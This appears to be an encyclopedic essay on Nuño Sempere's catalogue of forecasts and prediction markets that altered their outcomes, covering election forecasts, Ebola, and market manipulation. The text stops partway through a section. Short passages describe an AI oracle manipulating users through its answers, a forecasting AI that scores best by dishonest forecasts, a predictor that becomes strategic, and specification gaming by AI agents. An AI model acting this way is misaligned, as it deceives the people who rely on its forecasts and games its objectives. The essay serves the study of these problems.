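# Nuño Sempere's catalogue of prediction systems that altered what they predicted

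## What the post collects and how it sorts the cases

People can read forecasts about themselves and act on them. A published forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of an easy election win may lead some of the favorite's supporters to stay home. Someone who has bet on an event may also have a reason to interfere with it, or with the figures that settle the bet. In December 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere gathered examples of this kind in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI.

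Sempere says he started forecasting on two public platforms, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, and later did most of his forecasting with Samotsvety, a team that won the CSET-Foretell competition by a wide margin. He also built Metaforecast, a search tool that collects predictions from many platforms, and his team at Sentinel publishes a weekly brief on global risks.

The post responds to "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story that Abram Demski published on the same forum in October 2019. In Sempere's summary, the story is about a forecasting system that is ostensibly meant to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. Readers disagreed about how such a system would come to interfere. One reply, John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), described how this could happen without the system having any self-knowledge.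 The operators repeatedly ask the same question, and the system learns its previous answer each time and can forecast how people will respond, so its answers keep changing until it reaches one that stays the same. Sempere didn't take up that argument and instead looked for cases that had already happened.

### Prices, scores and oracles

Several of the cases come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The price of a contract can be read as a probability. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance of winning. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract. Buying pushes the price up, which is how traders' private knowledge gets into it. But a trader who knew nothing in advance and made the event happen receives the same payout.

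Forecasting contests without trading usually grade each stated probability against the result. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score. It doubles the probability given to the outcome that occurred, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

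| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Honesty is the best strategy for a rain forecaster, but only because the forecast cannot affect the weather. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and studies performative prediction, which is prediction that influences its own target. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A formula, here called a response function, gives the chance of a run that results from each forecast the AI might publish. In this example, three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are fixed points, meaning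 that they are still correct after readers have reacted.

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster in this example expects a score of 0.82 at the 10% fixed point, 0.52 at 60%, and 0.82 at 90%. An accurate forecast therefore gets the same expected score whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, and a lower one when the outcome is more uncertain. The forecaster also scores best by being dishonest, because announcing the run as a certainty raises its true chance to about 95% and gives an expected score of roughly 0.89, higher than any of the three accurate forecasts.

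Results like this matter to people who study oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI system that, for safety, only answers questions or makes forecasts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that most oracles would still have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional oracle, and the proper scoring rule is one of the objectives that Oesterheld and colleagues consider for real oracles.

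### Four problems taken from the story

Sempere draws four problems from the story and quotes a passage for each. He calls the first fixed-point problems or self-fulfilling prophecies, and illustrates them with a line about the stock market: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the forecast outcome more likely, while publishing a self-defeating one makes it less likely. LessWrong's topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls the second kind self-refuting. Sempere has no separate heading for self-defeating forecasts, but two of the cases he files under fixed points are self-defeating, if they fit either description.

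Sempere next describes what he calls a nudge towards legibility and predictability. Legibility is how easily an authority or a model can identify, count and predict people or things. A system rewarded for keeping its prediction errors small would do well in a world with few events that are hard to predict. The story illustrates this with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which it calls "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error."

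Markets for entropy create the opposite incentive to the boot. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, and the label covers markets that reward a trader for betting on an unlikely event and then causing it. The story mentions assassination, flooding the streets with jelly beans, and ruining one's own company after betting against it. A forecaster graded on average error gains when the world is predictable, while a trader gains most from a surprise that nobody else has priced in.

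The last problem is unwanted agency, in which the predictor begins to act strategically. In the quoted passage, the system has become "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically" and skews some of its outputs for purposes other than accuracy. The learning algorithm keeps it anyway because it is useful enough overall.

### The seven cases

Sempere introduces his examples by warning that "some are speculative", and he supports some better than others. The table lists his label for each case and the kind of evidence he cites.

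| Case | Sempere's label | Support he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fake opinion polls aimed at traders on PredictIt, a US political prediction market | Markets for entropy | Journalism, and a legal paper with further examples |
| Stock markets: rumoured purchases by famous investors, funds that take over the companies they bet on, insider trading | Self-fulfilling prophecies; markets for entropy | Anecdote, a magazine's description of one fund, a film plot, and the history of a cancelled Pentagon market |
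| Overconfident forecasts of a Clinton win in the 2016 US election | Fixed-point problems | His own conjecture about turnout, a theoretical paper on election predictions, and a newspaper article |
| A 2014 forecast of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases | Fixed-point problems | A study of how well Ebola forecasts performed |
| Coordinated survey answers on Replication Markets, a contest to predict which scientific findings will replicate | Markets for entropy | The organisers' newsletter, a comment, and his own speculation about motive |
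| Superforecasters (forecasters with outstanding records) learning to choose easier questions | Other | Inference from one piece of published advice |
| States imposing permanent surnames | Nudge towards legibility and predictability | A historical study |

None of the seven real-life cases carries the label of unwanted agency, the most alarming of the four problems. That is unsurprising, since the story poses this problem as a machine that learns to scheme, and in all seven cases people made the forecasts, placed the bets and kept the records. The push towards predictability has one example, which concerns tax rolls and conscription lists.

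Sempere applies some of his labels loosely. His definition of a market for entropy requires a trader who actively brings about the unlikely event, as the assassin in the story does, but two of the cases with that label are closer to cheating at a game. The fake polls moved prices but did not change who won an election. The people who coordinated their answers on Replication Markets may have been after prize money, and nothing they did made a scientific finding more or less likely to replicate.

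Sempere also connects the list to earlier work, including writing on specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, an AI agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They also imagine a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users but instead nudges them towards destinations that are easier to reach. This closely resembles a predictor that favours predictable people.

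The other link is to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Sempere thinks his examples will often be causal. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing the measure may not change the goal (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer does not improve it.

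Fake polls fit this description, since a forged poll can shift a price without shifting a vote. They fit the adversarial mechanism at least as well, because somebody is deliberately gaming the measure. The Ebola case hardly fits this description, because the claim is that publishing a frightening forecast affected the outcome by helping to set off the response that proved the forecast wrong.

Asking whether the forecast changed the outcome, or whether someone changed the price, the score or the measurement, is simpler than using either set of labels and sorts the cases better. The election and Ebola cases depend on the forecast having changed the outcome, so evidence for them has to show that people heard the forecast and behaved differently as a result. The fake polls changed a price, the Replication Markets case involved a change to a score, and the surnames case involved a change to the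 means of identifying and counting people, though people had to change their names to fit it. A chief executive who bets against the company and then ruins it does change an outcome, but the motive is the payout, and nobody needs to have believed the forecast. Cases where the outcome did change can therefore be sorted further by whether belief in the forecast or money from the bet caused the change.

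### Reception and Sempere's conclusion

LessWrong's editors curated the post, singling it out for wider attention. Their notice praised Sempere for finding real examples of ideas that had existed only as a vivid illustration: "It's confirming that the map actually matches the territory". That praise is generous for a list with an empty category and several admitted guesses, but it is fairer for the first three problems, where there is at least something to check.

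One commenter on the superforecaster case made two objections. The narrower one was that superforecasters look for questions on which they have an edge in information or skill, which need not be the easy ones. Anyone who skips a question receives the score of the group's median forecast, so forecasters are only choosing where to spend their effort, and their choice doesn't change the world outside the contest. Another commenter replied that the worry could apply to the firm that sets the questions, which might build a reputation by asking ones that look harder than they are. The first commenter accepted this for some questions, but thought the strategy would become less viable as clients set more of them.

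The commenter's broader objection was to the whole list: "Mostly, this type of interference is from real-world goals to predictions", and not the reverse. People distort forecasts to get money, publicity or an election win. The objection is right about the fake polls and Replication Markets, and it is serious because the post's title promises prediction systems interfering with the world. It is weaker against the Ebola and election cases, where the forecast allegedly influenced the event. The commenter also gave an example that involves both directions. In the first half of the twentieth century, American newspapers periodically carried charges that partisans were manipulating the reported betting odds on elections to create a bandwagon effect. If the charges were true, partisans distorted the forecast for a political goal, and did so because they expected the forecast to sway voters.

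In his short conclusion, Sempere offers no general theory of when a prediction system will interfere and no estimate of how often it happens. He asks readers for more examples, particularly of "prediction systems making the world more predictable", a category for which his only example was surnames. One reader replied with the example of a grocery store that sends its supplier a sales forecast and receives exactly that amount of stock. If twice as many customers turn up, the store still sells only what it forecast, and its records show a perfect prediction.

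## Published forecasts that change the behaviour they describe

A forecast affects its subject only if somebody uses it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, divide the process into four steps. First, somebody treats the forecast as credible, which may be because of the evidence behind it or only because the forecaster is famous or no other forecast is available. Second, they act on the forecast or pass it on. Third, the people or things it describes must be sensitive to this use. Fourth, the outcome moves towards the forecast if it is self-fulfilling, or away from it if it is self-defeating.

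King and Mertens take their standard example from a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to bloom intellectually, but they had picked the children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than their schoolmates. Later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects, but random selection gave the chosen children no head start, so their larger gains are good evidence that the forecast itself had an effect. None of Sempere's cases has a similar control.

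Publishing a traffic forecast often makes it less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that tells drivers leaving a concert that a small cross-country road is the fastest way home. The forecast is reasonable before the drivers hear it, but so many of them then take the road that it jams.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

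The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Correcting for the reaction doesn't obviously help, since people will react to the corrected forecast too.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with forecasts of prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year dealt with forecasts of elections. Both papers used a response function, y = R(P), where P is the published forecast and y is the outcome. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump), then at least one forecast is a fixed point, P = R(P), which means that the outcome matches the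 forecast even after it is published.

A drawing can prove this. In a square with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side, the forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

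In a hypothetical election, some of a candidate's supporters stay home when her forecasts look good. If a pollster publishes P as her predicted share of the vote, her actual share is R(P) = 0.52 − 0.5(P − 0.5). Each extra point in the forecast lowers her share by half a point.

| Published forecast | Actual share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | She wins, and the forecast is too low |
| 51.33% | 51.33% | She wins, and the forecast is correct |
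| 52% | 51% | She wins, and the forecast is too high |
| 55% | 49.5% | She loses, and the forecast is too high |

Setting R(P) equal to P gives 1.5P = 0.77, so the fixed point is about 51.33%. The pollster could find it by trial and error, starting from 52% and moving each time to the share that the last forecast would have produced. This gives 51%, then 51.5%, then 51.25%, converging on the fixed point. If the voters reacted three times as strongly, the same procedure would give 49%, 53.5% and 46.75%, swinging further away each time. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point would still exist, in this case at 50.8%, but it doesn't provide a way to find it.

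Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find a forecast that stays correct once published, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the invented election, if voters reacted only half as much as the pollster expected, a published forecast of 51.33% would lead to a vote of about 51.67%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

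There may also be no accurate forecast if voters' response is discontinuous. Suppose the candidate's supporters relax all at once when a forecast puts her above 50%, so that she gets 45% after any such forecast and 55% after any other. Every possible forecast is then wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around such jumps by allowing the forecaster to choose at random between forecasts. Here the pollster could toss a coin and publish either 50% or 50.1%. Her vote would average 50%, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average, although each one would miss by about five points. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response function in advance, but does need many rounds of forecasts and outcomes to learn from, and presidential elections come only every four years.

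### Forecasts that come true and change the winner

In the invented election, favourable forecasts hurt the candidate. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found the opposite in a survey experiment. Voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it (a bandwagon effect), and the experiment found no sign of sympathy votes for parties losing ground. This matters for the theorem because a response function that slopes upwards can cross the diagonal more than once.

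Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Any forecast of 47% or less discourages her supporters, and she gets 46%. Any forecast of 51% or more encourages them, and she gets 54%. Between those two levels, each extra point in the forecast adds two points to her vote. There are three fixed points, at 46%, 48% and 54%, where the result matches the published forecast. A pollster could therefore publish 54% and be right, with the candidate winning, or publish 46% and also be right, with the candidate losing an election she would have won without a forecast.

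Sempere quotes Simon's reassurance that at least one forecast always comes true without changing who wins. But a forecaster can't identify that forecast by its accuracy alone, because both pollsters have perfect records. King and Mertens observe that a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error that would prompt anyone to look for a mistake.

### Clinton and the 2016 forecasts

Sempere thinks it plausible that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton win lowered turnout in 2016 and so led to her defeat. He notes that Donald Trump's vote rose from about 63 million in 2016 to 74 million in 2020, while the Democratic vote rose from 66 million to 81 million. These totals are weak evidence for such an effect, because both parties gained millions of votes, the Democrats had a new candidate, and turnout can rise for many reasons unrelated to forecasts.

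He also quotes a newspaper article about people other than voters. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress shortly before the election that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails, and he later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor. Unlike the turnout story, this one includes testimony from the person who acted. But it doesn't show where Comey got the assumption, and ordinary polls also suggested that she would win.

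Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran two experiments to test whether election forecasts depress turnout. They suspected forecasts that give a probability of winning, because a narrow lead in votes can convert into a high probability. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate who has 52% in the polls with a standard error of two points. Newspapers used to call that a statistical dead heat, but it implies an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

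In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the preferred candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. People who saw a projected share of 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. But about 93% of every group said they would vote, so the experiment provided only slight, exploratory evidence about turnout.

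In each of the second experiment's five rounds, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. They could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When the stated chance was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4%, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9%. The stated vote share had no detectable effect. Telling people that they were playing in larger groups made no difference either, which suggests that they relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

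For comparison, forecasters in 2016 gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Michigan by 0.2, and winning all three would have made her president. Since a little under half of Wisconsin's voters chose her, she needed about 1.7% more votes there, and a smaller percentage in the other two states. The effects in the game are two to four times that size.

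The comparison leaves out that, in the game, forecasts discouraged the team that was behind about as much as the team that was ahead. If the same happened in 2016, Trump's supporters stayed home as well and much of the effect cancelled out. The forecasts could have lost Clinton the election only if they reached or discouraged her supporters more than his. Westwood and colleagues have some evidence for this. People who shared links to the main forecasting sites leaned left, and more than 30% of Democrats expected one candidate to win comfortably, which is unusually high for a recent election. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected a comfortable win were about 2.5% less likely to vote. But these are correlations, and none measures what a person did after seeing a forecast.

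Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the experiments contradicted the theory because they showed people to be underconfident. In one result consistent with his description, people who saw an 87% chance of winning estimated it at only about 70%. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both sides could be right, because people may lower the probability yet still imagine a landslide, and turnout may depend on whether the race feels close. Gelman rejected Silver's criticism but stayed undecided about whether forecasts can swing an election.

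Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found the same misreading of probabilities, but across four studies with 854 people they found no significant effect on intentions to vote. A member of Westwood's team replied that a survey cannot detect a fall when almost everyone says they will vote. Urminsky also argued that people misread probabilities least when a race is close, which is when a few missing voters could decide it. That is a good argument as long as forecasts are right about how close the race is. In 2016 they weren't, and voters in Michigan could have seen forecasts of a safe lead for Clinton, who lost the state by 0.2 points.

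Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout fell by 12 percentage points when people voted after exit polls from the mainland were released. Unlike Americans in 2016, however, those voters were almost certain of the result. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed real forecasts to 1,327 people during the 2022 US midterm elections and found that this slightly increased their intention to take part. That is some evidence against Sempere's conjecture, but this study also measured intentions rather than turnout. Nobody has shown that a probability forecast changed who voted in 2016, and one of Westwood's team accepted in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that their work cannot show whether forecasts were decisive.

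### The Ebola projection

Sempere's Ebola case comes from a study of how forecasts performed during the West African epidemic. One widely noticed projection in 2014 was for up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015. The affected countries went on to report fewer than 30,000.

The projection assumed that the epidemic would keep growing with no further intervention. Governments and aid organisations then intervened much more, so that condition never held, and the final toll cannot be used to judge whether the projection was right. A forecast fails when its conditions hold and it is still wrong. A sensible check is to compare the projection with case counts from the weeks before new help could have had much effect. Without such a check, anyone who makes an exaggerated forecast can claim afterwards that the warning worked.

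It is less clear whether this warning worked. The study that Sempere quotes reports that people later highlighted the projection as a "call to arms" that triggered the international response. These accounts are retrospective, and the governments that sent help could also see the deaths mounting. Sempere offers no records of officials citing the projection when they committed money or staff, which would be stronger evidence, and he says only that the forecast "may have played a role".

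If the projection did play a role, it was self-defeating, because publishing it helped lead to a much smaller number. Sempere files it under fixed-point problems, but 1.4 million was not a fixed point. The label makes more sense as a description of the forecaster's dilemma. If somebody had foreseen the response and published a figure of 30,000, it might have alarmed nobody, and the toll might have been far higher. To come true, a published figure would have had to frighten people into sending just enough help to produce that figure.

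Some institutions publish forecasts in the hope of preventing the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. When a student graduates because of that help, the prediction counts as an error for the model unless the district keeps track of who received help.

### Share and option prices

Sempere's stock-market example of a self-fulfilling forecast is the rise sometimes seen in the shares of companies that the investor Warren Buffett is rumoured to be buying. People who believe the rumour buy the shares, which raises the price. But Sempere gives no specific case, and such a rise has another explanation. Buffett has a long record of finding undervalued companies, so his interest may be real information about a company's value. False rumours would distinguish between the two explanations,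 especially if the price stayed up after investors learned that Buffett was not buying.

An error on the night of the 2018 US congressional elections comes closer to a test. Westwood and colleagues report that FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because of a mistake in interpreting partial vote counts. The Republicans' price on the prediction market PredictIt then rose above 50 cents on the dollar, and yields on US government bonds increased by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the same counts independently, but the timing suggests that many were following the forecast. Most people had already voted, so the error is unlikely to have affected the vote.

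A commenter on Sempere's post proposed a more lasting example, the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. According to the commenter, option prices had been close to random until then, and they converged on the formula once traders had it. Traders who trust the formula buy options that sell for less than the formula's price and sell those that sell for more, which pushes market prices towards it.

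In another commenter's version, prices roughly matched the theory before the formula appeared and matched it precisely afterwards. This commenter called the story possibly apocryphal and had never found a source for it. If prices were already close, the formula described the market before it influenced it. Prices could also have moved closer because trading became cheaper and easier, so a convincing test would have to show that traders were using the formula when the fit improved. The fit didn't last. Since the stock market crash of October 1987, options that protect against a large fall in share indexes have cost more than the formula implies, even though traders know the formula.

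### A forecast that limits the outcome

In the grocery example from the comments, only the supplier has to act on the store's forecast, by delivering that amount. Sales then equal the forecast or the demand, whichever is smaller. If customers want 200 loaves, every forecast from 0 to 200 is a fixed point, meaning that sales will match it exactly. Even a forecast of zero would be accurate. Only forecasts above 200 turn out wrong, because they leave unsold bread on the shelf. A manager who tries to reduce the recorded error will therefore learn to order too little.

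The same problem occurs outside shops. Perdomo proves that a forecasting rule can match outcomes closely enough to pass a very wide range of statistical tests and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Someone who looked only at the forecasts and the results would conclude that the forecaster was excellent. In the grocery store, they wouldn't see how many customers left without bread, but recording when the shelf emptied would be enough to reveal the mistake.

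## Markets that pay people to change the result or its measurement

A trader with money on an outcome may be able to change it herself, without waiting for people to react to a forecast. Suppose she buys N contracts for q dollars each, each pays $1 if an event happens, and she can make it happen at a cost of c dollars. If she does, she receives N dollars after paying Nq for the contracts, so her gain is N(1 − q) − c. Forcing the event is therefore profitable if she can buy more than c/(1 − q) contracts. If contracts sell for 5 cents and forcing the event costs $2,000, she needs just over 2,105 contracts, which she can buy for about $105.

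Unlikely events are especially attractive to people with little money. If the event happens, a $100 stake gains $100 before costs when it buys 200 contracts at 50 cents, but $9,900 when it buys 10,000 contracts at 1 cent. The cost c includes only what the trader herself pays. Starting a fire costs little and can do enormous damage, which is why several US senators objected when Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, took bets on the Southern California wildfires of January 2025.

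Thin trading limits the gain, because someone must take the other side of each bet and each purchase tends to raise the price of the next. If the price climbs steadily from 5 to 35 cents while she buys 10,000 contracts, she pays 20 cents on average and gains $8,000 before costs, not $9,500. She may also fail or get caught. If her action raises the chance of the event only to r, and she faces a penalty F with probability d, her expected gain is N(r − q) − c − dF. Lawmakers can raise F, and platforms can make the event harder to force or limit how many contracts one person may hold.

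Sempere's label "market for entropy" groups together four different acts: causing the event, falsifying the measurement that settles the bet, misleading other traders, and trading on secret information. The label fits the first two. Someone who misleads other traders can profit from the price change by selling before the event is decided, and someone with secret information only needs the current price to be wrong.

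### Causing the event

According to Sempere, insider-trading rules exist to keep chief executives from betting against their companies and then ruining them. That is only one of their purposes, as they also stop executives from trading on secrets about events they didn't cause. A US rule from 1934 targets such bets more directly by forbidding directors and officers to sell their own company's shares short, which is a way of betting that the price will fall.

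His real-life example is the hedge fund Third Point, whose founder, Daniel Loeb, likes to buy into troubled companies, replace their managers and return them to profit. The fund causes the event it has bet on, but this is hardly a problem if the company becomes more valuable, because the other shareholders gain too. In a prediction market, by contrast, every dollar one trader wins comes from another trader.

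DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing the Policy Analysis Market in 2001 for trading on political developments in the Middle East. When the plan attracted public attention in July 2003, senators condemned it as a market in terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon hastily cancelled it before it opened. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design it, rejected that description. He said the market was mainly meant to cover broad matters such as political stability and economic growth, and the stakes would be small. Small stakes are a good answer to the fear that somebody would kill for the payout, because the payout would not cover the cost of an attack. They are a weaker answer if the attack is cheap or the attacker would have gone ahead anyway.

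A commenter on Sempere's post described how someone could use a market without such limits to hire an attacker. The person who wants the attack bets a large sum that it won't happen, then waits for a stranger to take the other side of the bet and carry out the attack. If nobody does, the first person gets the money back.

Contracts on asset prices are easier to influence, because anyone can move a price by trading. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, investigated whether people who held this contract were trading Bitcoin in the last few seconds to decide the result. Polymarket settled the bets using a price that an outside service compiled from many exchanges. Dai, Jia and Yu compared trading on Binance, the largest of these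 exchanges, in the eight weeks after the launch with trading in earlier periods.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large in windows where the two outcomes looked about equally likely, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the bet. About a quarter of the price movement in these close windows then reversed within ten seconds, which would not be expected if real news had caused it.

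Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual final trading, about 1,600 of them, as manipulated. When late trading in these windows ran against a side that the market had given a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while small traders lost $7.6 million.

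These figures alone don't prove manipulation. Any large late trade can push the price across the threshold, whatever the trader's motive. The researchers also selected the 821 accounts by their profits, so the group may include traders who were just lucky. The group broke even in the other windows, but lucky traders probably would have too.

Dealers who had sold the contracts might also have been trading Bitcoin to hedge, or protect themselves against losses. The researchers reply that a dealer would build up a hedge gradually, and would have almost nothing left to hedge once one side was nearly certain to win. Hedging is therefore a poor explanation for the pushes that overturned near-certain results.

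The best evidence came when Polymarket changed its settlement rule in August 2026, after press coverage of the paper's first version. It began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The bursts of late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer overturned results. People trading Bitcoin on news would have had no reason to stop, which suggests that the bursts were meant to change the result.

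The paper also recommends longer windows. In its mathematical model, a final push can decide the bet only if earlier buying and selling have left the price close to the line. If one order in five comes from somebody who knows Bitcoin's true value and the rest are random, the chance that buys and sells exactly balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and about 4% after fifty. The data fit this, since trading rose by only about 7% at the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts.

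Somebody actually paid the price that settled each bet, so the manipulators caused the event rather than falsifying its measurement. But because the event was only a price at one instant, there is very little difference between the two.

### Falsifying the measurement

Gamblers have long tampered with weather records. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 report that speculators on rainfall in India were blocking pipes. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. Some altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to reject any report with erasures.

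Something similar apparently happened in Paris in April 2026. Polymarket was settling bets on the city's highest daily temperature with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 15 April, the temperature there jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The temperature had also spiked on 6 April. The contracts for those two days together attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each attracted more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

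NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader made $21,398 in profit from a $119 bet on the second spike. If each contract paid $1, the trader bought about 21,500 of them at roughly half a cent each. Some outlets reported that the bet was on a high of exactly 22°C, but Insurance Journal, citing Polymarket's data, reported a bet that the high would not be 18°C. Almost any large spike would have won the bet against 18°C, so nobody would have needed to control the reading precisely.

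No neighbouring station recorded the jump, which is strong evidence against a natural cause. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali told DL News, in *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough to cause it. Forum users suggested a battery-powered hair dryer, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause was unconfirmed. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings, so a false one could be dangerous.

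The French weather service, Météo-France, examined the instrument and its data and complained to the airport police. Prosecutors in Paris opened a cybercrime investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. In the notice, dated 17 July, the regulator still described the hacking of sensors only as a possibility and named no suspect. It said it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. It also criticised the lack of identity checks on users, which makes it harder to trace a suspicious bet to a person.

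Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. That removed the suspect instrument, but the bets still depended on a single station. The median reading from several stations would be a better choice, because the false reading on 15 April would have been the highest of the group and hardly affected the median.

Bettors can also pressure the person whose report settles a bet. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at *The Times of Israel*, said Polymarket users had threatened him to get a report about an Iranian missile strike near Jerusalem changed. The missile had already landed, but changing the report could have changed who won the bet. Fabian refused and went to the police, and Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the users involved. A commenter on Sempere's post gave an earlier example in which the threats concerned the event itself. The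 politician Andrew Yang apparently received death threats over a market on how many tweets he would post.

In Replication Markets, forecasters first answered a survey about whether scientific findings would replicate, then traded contracts on the same question. Replications would take a long time, so the organisers also paid prizes for the survey answers. They scored each answer against an estimate that an algorithm had derived from everybody's answers. A group that agreed to give the same unlikely answer could therefore shift the estimate towards that answer and score well.

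In the eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that made up about a third of the surveys. They wrote that some forecasts would have changed and the attackers would have won some prizes, "but neither so much as we feared." This is mildly reassuring about the algorithm, which was supposed to take a lot of coordination to defeat. The system was vulnerable because it used people's forecasts to decide which forecasts were right. Metaculus, another forecasting site, has questions that resolve partly according to users' predictions, and a commenter reported at least one instance of manipulation there.

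### Misleading other traders

In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll of Michigan's 2018 Senate race. It put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. The firm's website had appeared less than two weeks before the supposed survey ended. On PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to close at 70.

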